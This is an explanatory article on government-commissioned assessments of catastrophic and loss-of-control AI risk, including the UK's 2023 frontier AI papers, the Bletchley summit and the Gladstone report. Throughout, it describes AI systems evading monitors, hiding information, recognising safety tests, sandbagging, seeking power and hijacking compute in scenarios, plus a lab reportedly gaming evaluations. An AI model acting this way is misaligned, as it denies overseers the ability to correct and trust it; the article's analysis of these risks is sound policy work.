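# Government-commissioned assessments of catastrophic and loss-of-control AI risk

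## What is a government assessment of catastrophic AI risk, and how is one made?

A government assessment of catastrophic AI risk is a document in which officials, or outside experts at their request, judge whether advanced AI could cause mass death or comparable harm, or escape human control. Most of the public ones come from the United States and Britain. In December 2022 the US Congress ordered a study of threats to human civilization, including emerging technologies. British departments published papers on AI in October 2023, ahead of a summit of governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park. By February 2026 a panel of scientists backed by more than 30 countries had issued two editions of a joint report, and a British state body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), was testing leading models itself.

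The conclusions these documents can support vary a good deal, depending largely on who wrote them and whether the judgments came from conversations, published papers, secret intelligence or experiments on a model.

### Who writes them, and for whom

Some governments pay outside organisations to do the assessment. The US State Department paid Gladstone AI, a small company, for a report on AI and national security that came out in March 2024. The British government commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how to respond if people lose control of an AI system, according to the House of Lords Library. In arrangements like these, officials set the question, and the contractor chooses whom to interview, weighs the evidence and signs the conclusions.

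Other assessments exist because a law or an executive order demands them. The 2022 act, now part of the U.S. Code, gave the Secretary of Homeland Security one year to report to Congress on global catastrophic and existential risk, with a fresh report every ten years. Congress fixed the contents too. Each report must include:

- expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences;
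- a list of threats that takes in even the very unlikely ones;
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over ten years, and why;
- an account of whatever limits the department's ability to judge.

The act's definition of these threats covers accidental and intentional threats from emerging technologies but does not name AI. A legal duty of this kind does not specify who must write the assessment, and Homeland Security commissioned RAND to write it. The same department wrote a report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons because an October 2023 executive order required it.

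Agencies also write their own assessments. The UK Cabinet Office coordinates the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a classified assessment. US intelligence agencies publish a yearly threat assessment, and AISI reports on its own tests. The International AI Safety Report, the joint report of the 30-odd countries, doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because governments commissioned it and independent experts wrote it.

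Contracted reports usually state that their contents are not government policy, and some papers by officials do too. Without this disclaimer, a department that publishes a call for a new law or agency could seem to have promised one. Authors can also write more freely if ministers will not have to defend every sentence. The disclaimer means that no minister or agency has adopted the conclusions, so a contractor's warning should not be read as the government's view. It does not mean that officials reject the conclusions or that the evidence is poor, and in the case of a contracted report, the government chose the question and paid for the work. The International AI Safety Report goes further and makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian government's page on the *International AI safety report 2026* notes.

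### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes them as systems that can support many kinds of work, from coding and scientific reasoning to planning and tool use. Because the definition is relative, the frontier models of 2023 no longer qualify, and an assessment of them becomes outdated as more capable models replace them.

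Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Regulators like this measure because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. It is only a rough proxy for ability, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. Model weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and try to remove its safeguards with further training, so theft of the weights is itself a security problem.

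"Catastrophic" has no agreed size, and two governments can use the word for events that differ in scale by a factor of a million. The American statute uses "global catastrophic risk" for events that would significantly harm or set back civilization at the global scale, and "existential risk" for human extinction. In the UK government's 2023 risk register, "catastrophic" is the top band for deaths and starts at just over 1,000.

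The assessments sort the dangers into two broad groups, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example to build a weapon or break into a power grid. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, which can happen without anyone intending harm. The House of Lords Library's summary of the 2025 International AI Safety Report describes two routes to loss of control.

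On the passive route, people stop exercising real oversight, even though the AI does nothing to resist them. The system's decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to check. Staff may trust automated decisions too much (automation bias), or competition may push organisations to automate more than they can supervise. On the active route, the system undermines oversight, for instance by hiding information or evading its monitors. Someone might have designed it to do so, or it could happen by accident through a failure of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. If developers specify a goal badly, the system may pursue something they never wanted, and deceiving them may help it do so.

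People disagree about where loss of control begins. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found that some definitions require only a loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others require that there be no clear path to regaining control. It proposes three grades instead: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The choice of definition affects how many incidents are counted. If an agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) ignores its instructions for an hour until an engineer shuts it down, the incident counts as loss of control under a loose definition but not under a strict one.

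### Where the judgments come from

Asking experts takes the fewest resources of any method and, for an event without precedent, is often the only way to get a numerical estimate. These estimates vary widely. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%, a 250-fold gap.

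Lohn thinks that part of the gap comes from the question itself. If a die has three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, people can give different answers for the chance of rolling a star. Someone who extrapolates from the visible faces will answer 1/3, someone who counts only the star they have seen will answer 1/6, and someone who counts every face that *could* have a star will answer 4/6. The roll is random, but the hidden faces are a matter of ignorance, and Lohn argues that ignorance dominates in AI risk. Lohn proposes splitting each judgment into three shares that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. A stated probability of 0.25 could then come from an expert who claims to know a lot (0.25, 0.75, 0) or from one who admits to knowing almost nothing (0.001, 0.003, 0.996).

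*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* takes a harsher view. It argues that extinction through AI is too unlike any past event for its probability to be estimated from history, and that no adequate theory exists from which to derive one. Interviews can still turn up unpublished facts, but an assessment's authors choose whom to interview, and readers cannot check what anonymous employees said.

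A literature review with an expert panel avoids that problem, because anyone can look up the sources. Its usual weakness is delay. The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, and an update on capabilities was already out by October. A panel also tends to settle on wording that most members can accept, which may understate a minority view that later turns out to be right.

Planners can instead use scenarios, writing out how a disaster might unfold, then asking what it would damage and who would have to respond. *Dark Speculation* (2025) recommends doing this for frontier AI in repeated rounds of imagining plausible catastrophes, then assigning losses and probabilities to them. It acknowledges that the central difficulty is that nobody can list all the relevant events. A single scenario can also mislead when it is used to represent a whole family of risks. The Royal Academy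 of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which grew out of a review that the Cabinet Office commissioned in 2021, warns that different versions of one risk can call for quite different responses.

Direct testing is the assessment method closest to an experiment. Evaluators give a model a task, such as breaking into a simulated network, and record what it does. Unlike interviews and scenarios, this produces results from a real system. However, models have learned to tell safety tests from ordinary use, as Fattahi (2026) reports in a briefing on the International AI Safety Report 2026, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model's abilities also don't determine how much harm it will cause. The Federation of American Scientists uses a standard formula from national security, risk = threat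 × vulnerability × consequence. A capability test measures part of the threat, but not vulnerability or consequence.

The remaining method is intelligence judgement, in which analysts combine secret and open information and say what they think it means. The best-known failure is the American estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The National Intelligence University counts it among the estimates that used terms for confidence without explaining them. The estimate also helped prompt Congress to demand better standards in 2004. American and British analysts must now keep information separate from assumption, as the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* sets out. The method suits misuse better than loss of control, because misuse involves a hostile group or state with plans to uncover. An accidental loss of control involves no such plans, so more of the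 judgement has to rest on assumption.

### What "unlikely" means

Intelligence analysts use estimative language, fixed words that stand for ranges of probability. The American terms come from *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the British ones from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). British analysts prefer words to bare percentages because a figure like 55% would suggest more precision than most intelligence can support.

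| US term | US range | British term | British range (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| very unlikely | 5–20% | highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| unlikely | 20–45% | unlikely | 25–35% |
| roughly even chance | 45–55% | realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| likely / probable | 55–80% | likely / probable | 55–75% |
| very likely | 80–95% | highly likely | 80–90% |
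| almost certain | 95–99% | almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

The two vocabularies do not quite match. An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale. Both systems treat confidence separately from likelihood, so an analyst can call something unlikely and add that the evidence for that judgment is limited. ODNI forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

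The lowest band in the table is too wide for assessing catastrophes. A British analyst would use the same phrase for a 4% chance and a 0.01% chance, although the first is 400 times the second. For a risk of mass death, that difference could determine how much a government should spend on prevention.

### Scoring a risk on a matrix

Emergency planners score each risk for likelihood and impact and plot it on a grid, so that they can compare risks as different as floods and terrorist attacks. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the current version. Officials first describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then estimate the chance that it happens within five years, or two years for malicious acts. A chance below 0.2% scores 1, 0.2–1% scores 2, 1–5% scores 3,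 5–25% scores 4, and anything higher scores 5. Impact is also scored from 1 to 5. The 2023 register based this score on deaths, economic cost, disruption and other harm, with 41–200 deaths pointing to a 3, 201–1,000 to a 4 and more than 1,000 to a 5.

In an invented example, a chemical explosion would kill 300 people. Based on records from similar plants, the estimated rate is one explosion every 200 years, or 0.5% a year. The chance over five years is 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%, so the explosion scores 3 for likelihood and, on deaths alone, 4 for impact. If the true rate were half or double the estimate, the five-year chance would be 1.2% or 4.9%, and the score would stay the same, so ordinary errors in an estimate based on decent records don't change the score.

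In Lohn's example, the sceptics put the probability of extinction through AI by 2100 at 0.001, and the concerned group puts it at 0.25. If the risk is constant over the 75 years to 2100, which is a guess, the sceptics' estimate becomes about 0.007% per five years and scores 1 for likelihood, while the concerned group's becomes about 1.9% and scores 3. No existing record can settle which group is right. The impact score doesn't help either, because extinction gets a 5, the same as an accident that kills 1,500 people.

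Such a risk may never reach the grid. Older guidance for the classified British assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, generally called for evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year, or of attackers with the intent and the means. Officials could leave out a risk because there was too little evidence to assess it. This filter is sensible for a planning tool, but it makes a risk's absence from the list weak evidence that the risk is small.

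The Royal Academy of Engineering found likelihood especially hard to quantify for malicious threats and for events that have never occurred. It proposed plotting impact against preparedness instead, while keeping likelihood for hazards with good historical data. The likelihood-impact matrix can still be defended, because planners use it mainly to prepare for consequences that many disasters share, such as power cuts and mass casualties, and those preparations help whatever the cause. Britain leaves AI itself off the matrix and assesses it separately as a "chronic", or slow-moving, risk.

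### The main documents, 2022–2026

| Date | Document | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2022 | Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | US Congress; orders an assessment |
| October 2023 | *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*; *Future risks of frontier AI* | British government departments |
| March 2024 | Gladstone report | Gladstone AI, for the US State Department |
| April 2024 | Report on AI and CBRN threats | US Department of Homeland Security, under an executive order |
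| October 2024 | *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* | RAND, for Homeland Security, under the 2022 act |
| January 2025 | International AI Safety Report, first edition | Independent experts, for some 30 countries |
| March 2025 | *Annual Threat Assessment* | US intelligence agencies |
| July 2025 | *Chronic Risks Analysis* | British government |
| July 2025 | Report on preparing for loss-of-control incidents | RAND Europe, for the British government |
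| October 2025 | Annual threat update | Director General of MI5, Britain's domestic security service |
| December 2025 | *Frontier AI Trends Report* | AISI |
| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report, second edition | Independent experts, with the backing of more than 30 countries |
| July 2026 | *National Risk Register 2026* | British government |

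## What did Britain's papers of October 2023 say about losing control of AI?

On 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, the British government published three papers on frontier AI. Its press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, quotes the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, calling Britain the first country to formally summarise the technology's risks. All three papers cover misuse. The two that relied on published research and outside experts also discuss loss of control prominently, but the one that drew on secret intelligence barely mentions it.

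### The discussion paper

The main document, *Frontier AI*, came from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and lists no individual authors. Eight outside experts with differing views on extreme risks commented on it. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, both take the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, is a well-known sceptic. The department stated that the paper represented neither government policy nor the reviewers' views, so Bengio's name on it doesn't mean he endorsed any particular claim.

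The paper explains how people could lose control of AI by the passive and active routes described earlier. On the passive route, it says, organisations already use slightly misaligned systems, such as recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients. They keep using these systems because they cost less than people or do the job at least as well. As AI improves, competition strengthens that incentive, and users who overestimate its reliability hand over more critical work. Eventually so much of the economy depends on AI that taking back control becomes expensive and risky. Society may then drift against its long-term interests, even though no developer intended this and many people can see it happening. The department compared the problem to climate change.

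The active route requires a system with both a disposition to reduce human control and the capability to succeed when people try to stop it. A malicious person could supply the disposition, for instance by giving the system a goal of self-preservation. It could also arise by accident:

1. Nobody knows how to ensure that a highly advanced AI system pursues only the goals its developers intended.
2. Many unintended goals would be easier to achieve with less human control.
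3. A system that consistently acts to advance its goals might therefore reduce human control without any instruction to do so.

The department pointed to early signs of AI capability in manipulation, hacking and self-replication. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one side, and they were considerably more likely to agree with that side in a later survey. Other researchers had found that larger models lied more persuasively in simple deception games. No system could yet copy itself and keep itself running online unaided, but AI agents had managed some of the tasks involved.

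None of this comes close to demonstrating loss of control. Changing opinions in a writing exercise is much easier than defeating people who are trying to switch a system off, and the recommendation and medical algorithms weren't frontier models. The third step in the accidental case is a conjecture about how future systems will choose their actions. But the department didn't claim much more than the evidence allowed. It wrote that current capabilities were too weak to pose significant risks, and that a catastrophe would also require AI to have some control over important systems, such as military or financial ones. It said this "remains a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". It gave no probability and concluded that the risks needed more research "regardless of likelihood".

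### Five scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science, which supports the UK government's chief scientific adviser, wrote *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). More than 50 experts contributed, and their estimates of when an early form of AGI might arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never.

With disagreement that wide, a single forecast would have been of little use. Officials instead identified five "critical uncertainties", factors that would strongly shape the risks but that nobody could predict with confidence:

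- how capable the systems become;
- who owns and can use them, and whether chips or data run short;
- how well safety measures work;
- how widely people and businesses use AI, and for what;
- how far countries cooperate or compete.

The office combined these factors using workshops and a technique called general morphological analysis, in which planners list several possible outcomes for each factor, then look for combinations that could plausibly occur together. If each of the five factors had three outcomes, there would be 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so most of the work is discarding the inconsistent ones and choosing a few that differ in useful ways. More than 30 experts and several government departments helped the office produce five scenarios.

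- *Unpredictable advanced AI.* In the late 2020s open-source developers combine AI systems into agents that plan and act with startling autonomy. Some agents hijack data and computing power to finish their tasks, and malicious users attack infrastructure and public services. Scientists also make a series of rapid discoveries.
- *AI disrupts the workforce.* Large technology firms control narrow but capable systems that automate work in fields such as accounting and transport. The systems mostly behave as their operators expect, but unemployment rises and the public turns against them.
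- *AI "Wild West".* Many companies, open-source groups and authoritarian states run moderately capable systems. Authorities struggle with the sheer volume of fraud, voice cloning and theft of trade secrets.
- *Advanced AI on a knife edge.* A big company launches a system that it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The system passes the agreed checks and brings large benefits, but evaluators worry that it recognises their tests and conceals things from them. Some researchers fear that it could improve itself beyond anyone's control.
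- *AI disappoints.* Persistent errors and a shortage of good data slow progress, and investors move on to fusion energy and quantum computing. Safety researchers use the extra time to make breakthroughs, though some misuse continues.

Officials attached no probabilities to the five scenarios, so the serious problems in all of them do not mean that officials thought a bad outcome was likely. They left out new government interventions and any largely benign future because they wanted policymakers to test ideas against difficult conditions. In its fuller *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), GO-Science acknowledged that it had worked quickly to meet the summit's deadline and might have missed some evidence.

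People lose some control of AI in the first scenario, where agents take over computers, and might lose it completely in the fourth. Models already recognise some safety tests, which is earlier than in the fourth scenario.

### "Insufficient evidence to rule out"

In the same document, the UK government's scientists made the most widely repeated claim in the three papers, that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from highly capable future frontier AI if it was misaligned or inadequately controlled. They used "existential" to mean human extinction or societal collapse, which is broader than the American statute's definition.

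They reasoned that, to pose such a threat, an AI system would have to be given or gain control of systems with significant impacts, such as weapons or finance, and then manipulate them while defeating people's countermeasures. The office described three ways this might happen. A self-improving system could pursue a goal in a harmful way and avoid correction or shutdown. One company's model could come to run many key systems, which could then fail together. Or people could become irreversibly dependent on AI that they do not fully understand.

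Ruling out a loss of control would require showing either that the dangerous capabilities will never appear or that safeguards will hold if they do. The experts could not agree on either point. They broadly agreed on which capabilities were the most worrying, including self-improvement, evading shutdown and behaving differently in training than in deployment. But they disagreed about whether these could emerge without anyone designing them, and there were no agreed tests for them. They also disagreed about whether developers could build a reliable off switch.

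The office also reported that many experts thought disaster very unlikely and saw few plausible routes to it. Others objected that nobody could independently test claims about hypothetical capabilities, and that worrying about them would draw attention away from more certain harms. The office warned that many of the people predicting imminent AGI had a commercial interest in it, which was "highly likely" to influence what industry figures said in public and in private. Its own contributors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as many academics.

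The summary also says that many experts consider an existential threat "highly unlikely", which the probability yardstick later in the document defines as a 10–20% chance. The sceptics surely meant something lower, since a 10–20% chance of extinction or collapse would be a national emergency. The main text instead uses "very low likelihood", which is not on the yardstick. Both phrases summarise other people's opinions, and the office never gave its own estimate.

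### The paper that drew on intelligence

The remaining paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, covers AI systems that create text, images and other content. It draws on intelligence assessments as well as research, expert advice and open sources. It does not identify which judgments came from which source, and it gives no confidence levels.

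"Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025" barely covers loss of control. It considers only the period up to 2025, excludes military uses and concentrates on criminals, terrorists and other people with hostile intentions. The closest it comes is a warning about unanticipated risks from the unpredictability of AI systems.

Nothing in the published papers shows that British intelligence had assessed AI as a possible threat to humanity's existence, but this was easy to miss at the time. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that the new publications included an assessment by the intelligence communities. The Journal (2023), an Irish news site, then reported the "insufficient evidence" line as the finding of a study based partly on UK intelligence. The Government Office for Science, however, had described its sources as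 expert engagement and desk research. Its acknowledgements thank officials from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, among many other bodies, but that doesn't make the paper an intelligence judgment.

Because the authors used the official yardstick, it is possible to check several of their forecasts.

| Forecast for the period to 2025 | Stated likelihood | By the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
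| Developers release larger, better language models | almost certain (95–100%) | happened |
| Open models overtake the leading commercial ones | highly unlikely (10–20%) | did not happen |
| Criminals use AI for more frequent and sophisticated fraud and impersonation | highly likely (80–90%) | happened |
| AI fully automates computer hacking | unlikely (25–35%) | did not happen, but came close |
| Physical supply chains still impede sophisticated physical attacks | almost certain (95–100%) | probably held |

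Open models came closer than this table suggests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek publicly released the weights of R1, which nearly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. On fraud, Professional Security published an account of attackers who used live deepfakes on a video call in 2024 to steal $25 million.

The hacking forecast held. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude for 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, with people stepping in at a few decision points. That is short of full automation, and the estimate of a 25–35% chance looks sensible in hindsight. Officials were also right to expect that AI would mostly amplify existing threats. The second International AI Safety Report found increasing concern about deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks, according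 to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, and officials had flagged all three in 2023.

Physical attacks are harder to judge. According to the same Professional Security account, people had used AI to help plan violent acts by the end of 2025, but no sophisticated chemical or biological attack was publicly known to have depended on it. Lack of knowledge was becoming less of an obstacle. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* already compared models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols. It is unclear whether supply chains prevented an attack or whether nobody competent tried.

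Some of the other forecasts were almost certain to prove right. The authors wrote that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026, and that unanticipated threats would almost certainly emerge. The forecasting record is good overall, but it covers misuse over about two years, so it offers little guidance on whether the other two papers were right about loss of control.

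### What follows from being unable to rule something out?

Very little follows from the mere fact that officials could not rule out an outcome. In 2023 they also could not rule out that faster AI development would prevent a pandemic, which someone could have used to argue for removing every restriction. To choose a policy, a government needs some idea of how bad the outcome would be, how much a measure would reduce its probability and what drawbacks the measure would have.

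A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing numbers. Suppose a government values each life at £2 million and has a population of 67 million. Extinction would then cost it £134 trillion, ignoring foreigners and future generations. A measure is worth its price if

reduction in probability × £134 trillion > cost of the measure.

Sunak said Britain had already put £100 million into its AI taskforce. A research programme of that size would need to reduce the chance of extinction by only about 1 in 1.3 million to be worth the money. A long pause in AI development that cost the country £100 billion would need to reduce it by about 1 in 1,300. Knowing only that extinction is possible isn't enough to tell whether either measure would be worth it.

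The cheap programme is easy to justify, but that is also a reason for suspicion, because the same reasoning would justify a programme against almost any imaginable doomsday. AI differs from an arbitrary fear because the papers described a mechanism and named warning signs that researchers could look for, such as a model that evades shutdown or behaves differently when tested. Looking for these signs can provide evidence about the risk, and it costs little compared with the possible loss. The papers therefore support research and testing, but justifying a pause would require a further argument about probability.

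The discussion paper's phrase "regardless of likelihood" goes too far, though. If the risk were known to be negligible, the research money would do more good elsewhere. The better argument is that nobody knew the likelihood and research might narrow the range of estimates.

Sunak reasoned similarly in the speech. He said that losing control was an unlikely and uncertain risk, and not something to lose sleep over, but that the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act. He also cited warnings from leading developers, without mentioning the Government Office for Science's caution about their commercial motives. He announced a state institute to test models, today's AISI, but argued against rushing to regulate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". He thus treated limited knowledge as a reason to test models but not yet to legislate.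 These positions are compatible provided that test results can eventually change the answer on legislation, but the speech did not set out what result would do so.

### The critics, and the reply

Many objections at the time were about priorities more than logic. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported that experts thought the government was still too focused on catastrophic but speculative risks when AI was already doing real harm. Gill and Shepley (2023), in *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence*, made a milder criticism for the Institute for Government, a think tank. They expected the summit to concentrate on international risk and regulation, and wanted ministers to prepare for AI's effects at home as well.

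The same disagreement surfaced at the summit. The UK government published summaries of the roundtables as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). One group, led by Marietje Schaake of the Stanford Cyber Policy Institute, concluded that known frontier AI already posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". It wanted governments to make better use of their existing tools.

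The UK government replied to critics in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), saying that work on frontier risks and work on existing harms are not mutually exclusive. The Government Office for Science had earlier come somewhat closer to the critics' view. It argued that measures against today's harms were good preparation for some future ones, and that focusing on unpredictable risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient".

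This reply works for measures that serve both purposes, such as better testing, reporting rules for developers and research into how models reach their outputs. It works less well for money and ministers' attention, since an official who spends a day on self-replicating AI can't spend it on biased benefit decisions. None of the three papers compared what an extra pound would achieve in each area, so they could not settle the dispute. But it is unfair to say they ignored present harms. The discussion paper covers bias, jobs and false information at length, and it described the overarching risk as a loss of trust that would deny people the technology's benefits.

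### At Bletchley Park

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, chaired the roundtable on loss of control. According to the UK government's summary, the group judged that current systems were relatively easy to control because they needed human prompting and generally failed at planning over time. It found that current models posed no existential risk, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially evaded human control. The summary also includes the Government Office for Science's "insufficient evidence" sentence, almost word for word.

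According to the summary, the group then drew a much bolder conclusion than the papers had. It said that it might be suitable to act in the near term through greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier AI development, "or potentially even a pause". The summary doesn't explain how the group got from an open scientific question to a possible pause, but it does note that restrictions would achieve little if bad actors could get around them.

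The formal agreement was more cautious. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union backed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It does not use the words "existential", "extinction" or "loss of control". A text that so many governments had to accept was likely to be milder than a discussion paper. The signatories still recognised that AI might cause catastrophic harm without anyone intending it, but they did not endorse the claim that it might end humanity.

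Sunak (2023) described the outcome in stronger terms in his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. He said participants had examined risks up to and including "losing control of AI completely", and presented the declaration as the first international statement on the nature of all those risks.

The declaration's signatories committed to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to developing policies suited to their own circumstances. The declaration banned nothing and set no limits on training. The attending countries also backed an expert report led by Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report, and a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to cooperate on testing new models before release. Participants left the more demanding proposals to later summits in South Korea and France. One of these proposals would have required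 developers to prove a model safe before deploying it.

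## What did the Gladstone report claim, and what was its evidence?

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a report for the US State Department, claimed that frontier AI development already posed "urgent and growing risks to national security", with human extinction as the worst case. This was a much stronger claim than British officials had made less than five months earlier, in October 2023, when they said that they could not rule out an existential threat from AI. Harris, Harris and Beall wrote the report for Gladstone AI, a company of four people, after spending more than a year talking to officials, outside experts and staff of the leading AI companies. Much of the dispute over their evidence concerns how well those conversations support the report's claims.

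### How a four-person company got the job

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris had founded an AI start-up. In 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 convinced them that making models larger would bring rapid progress. VentureBeat reported that they checked this idea with researchers at the leading labs, left their company to study the risks and began briefing defence and security officials.

At the early briefings, from 2021, officials agreed that the risks were significant but told the brothers that another team or department was responsible, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. In late 2021 the brothers found an office that would take on the problem, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which already dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In October 2022 the bureau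 invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract in November, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Gladstone had briefed the bureau before it asked for bids, so the company helped persuade its customer that the question mattered and was then paid to answer it. This may have been hard to avoid, since Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the founders had seen no other independent source of such advice. But the contract is weak evidence that the government had noticed a danger on its own.

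After thirteen months of work, Gladstone delivered the 247-page report on 26 February 2024 and released it to the public on 11 March. That same day, the third author, Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who had already left the company, launched a super PAC (a political fundraising group) to campaign for AI safety laws. Egan reported in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that a State Department official confirmed the commission to CNN but repeated the usual disclaimer about government policy. The department did not tell TIME whether the bureau had added AI to its list.

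### The argument

Harris and colleagues define catastrophic risks as risks of catastrophic events "up to and including events that would lead to human extinction", but set no minimum severity. They define AGI as a system that can outperform people in every economically and strategically relevant field, for instance by producing long-term plans that would probably work in the real world. Many other definitions require only that a system match people at most tasks.

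The Gladstone report defines loss of control as a failure of alignment in a system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". This strict definition excludes passive loss of control, in which people gradually stop overseeing AI systems.

Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The frontier labs are racing to build AGI, and have said that they intend or expect to get there by the end of the decade or sooner.
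2. The first to succeed would probably take most of the profits, so each lab has an immediate reason to favour speed over safety and security.
3. Security at the labs is too weak to stop a sophisticated attacker from stealing a model, and a developer who publishes a model's weights can never take them back.
4. Attackers with such a model could eventually use it for catastrophic cyber or biological attacks, which the authors call weaponization.
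5. Nobody knows how to align AGI. A very capable system with the wrong goals would probably seek power, because power helps with most goals, and people might then lose control of it.
6. Weaponization and loss of control therefore both threaten national security, and the government must intervene.

The intervention they had in mind included a new regulator and a legal ceiling on training compute.

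The Gladstone report's case about weaponization depends much less on AGI than its case about loss of control. A stolen model doesn't have to be an AGI to help someone attack a power grid, though the report conceded that no existing system could carry out such an attack by itself. The report called AGI the "primary driver" of loss of control. Krietzberg, in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, called this reliance on AGI a glaring hole in the report. That is a fair objection to the loss-of-control case, but someone who thinks AGI is impossible could still accept the weaponization case and want the labs to secure their model weights.

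The race to build AGI is easy to document. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Nvidia had all said publicly that AGI could arrive by 2028, although the Gladstone report acknowledged that companies might have reasons to exaggerate. The report relied largely on interviews for its claims about safety and security inside the labs, and largely on theory for its claims about how a future AGI would behave.

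### What 200 conversations can show

The authors spoke to more than 200 people, including government staff from the United States, Britain and Canada, cloud providers, security specialists and contacts at the labs. In the GZERO Media interview *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris said that they had sought out sceptics as well as worried researchers, and that specialists in weapons of mass destruction from across the US government had tried to find flaws in the analysis.

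One insider described a lab that had tested newly improved autonomous agents without monitoring or controls. If that account is true, one witness is enough to establish it, whatever the other 199 people thought, but the Gladstone report names neither the witness nor the lab.

The claims about security are the most persuasive part. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* quotes the report as saying that "many" technical staff privately thought their own lab could not withstand a sustained theft attempt by a sophisticated attacker. Technical staff are well placed to judge this, and they gain little by criticising their lab's defences. The report added that such thefts would probably succeed, "if they have not already", unless the government directly helped the labs. No stolen frontier model had surfaced publicly by then, but that could mean that the defences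 had held, that no sophisticated attacker had tried, or that a thief had kept the theft secret.

Another insider, with direct knowledge of one lab, thought the lab was gaming its safety evaluations. The Gladstone report explained that a developer who knows the questions in advance can give a model a little extra training to pass, and that training a model to hide dangerous behaviour is easier than removing the behaviour. It concluded that evaluations can reveal a dangerous capability but can't confirm that one is absent. This conclusion holds whether or not the accusation was true, because it rests on reasoning that anyone can follow.

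Quotations from insiders are much less useful for finding out how common a worry is. On whether the labs were ready to prevent a loss of control, the authors cited three people. Suppose that only 5% of lab staff were seriously worried, and that interviewers spoke to 100 of them chosen at random. The chance of finding at least three worried people would be

1 − (0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ + 4,950 × 0.05² × 0.95⁹⁸) ≈ 88%.

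If half the staff were worried, the chance of finding three alarming quotations would be practically 100%. Finding three is almost as likely if few staff are worried, so the quotations are very weak evidence of how widespread the worry is.

Gladstone's interviewers did not choose people at random. Jeremie Harris told TIME that the project had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their employers would avoid catastrophe. Worried employees had more reason to talk to Gladstone than their contented colleagues did. Gladstone could have partly corrected for this by asking everyone it met at the labs the same question and publishing the share who gave each answer. Without such figures, "many" could mean ten people or most of a department.

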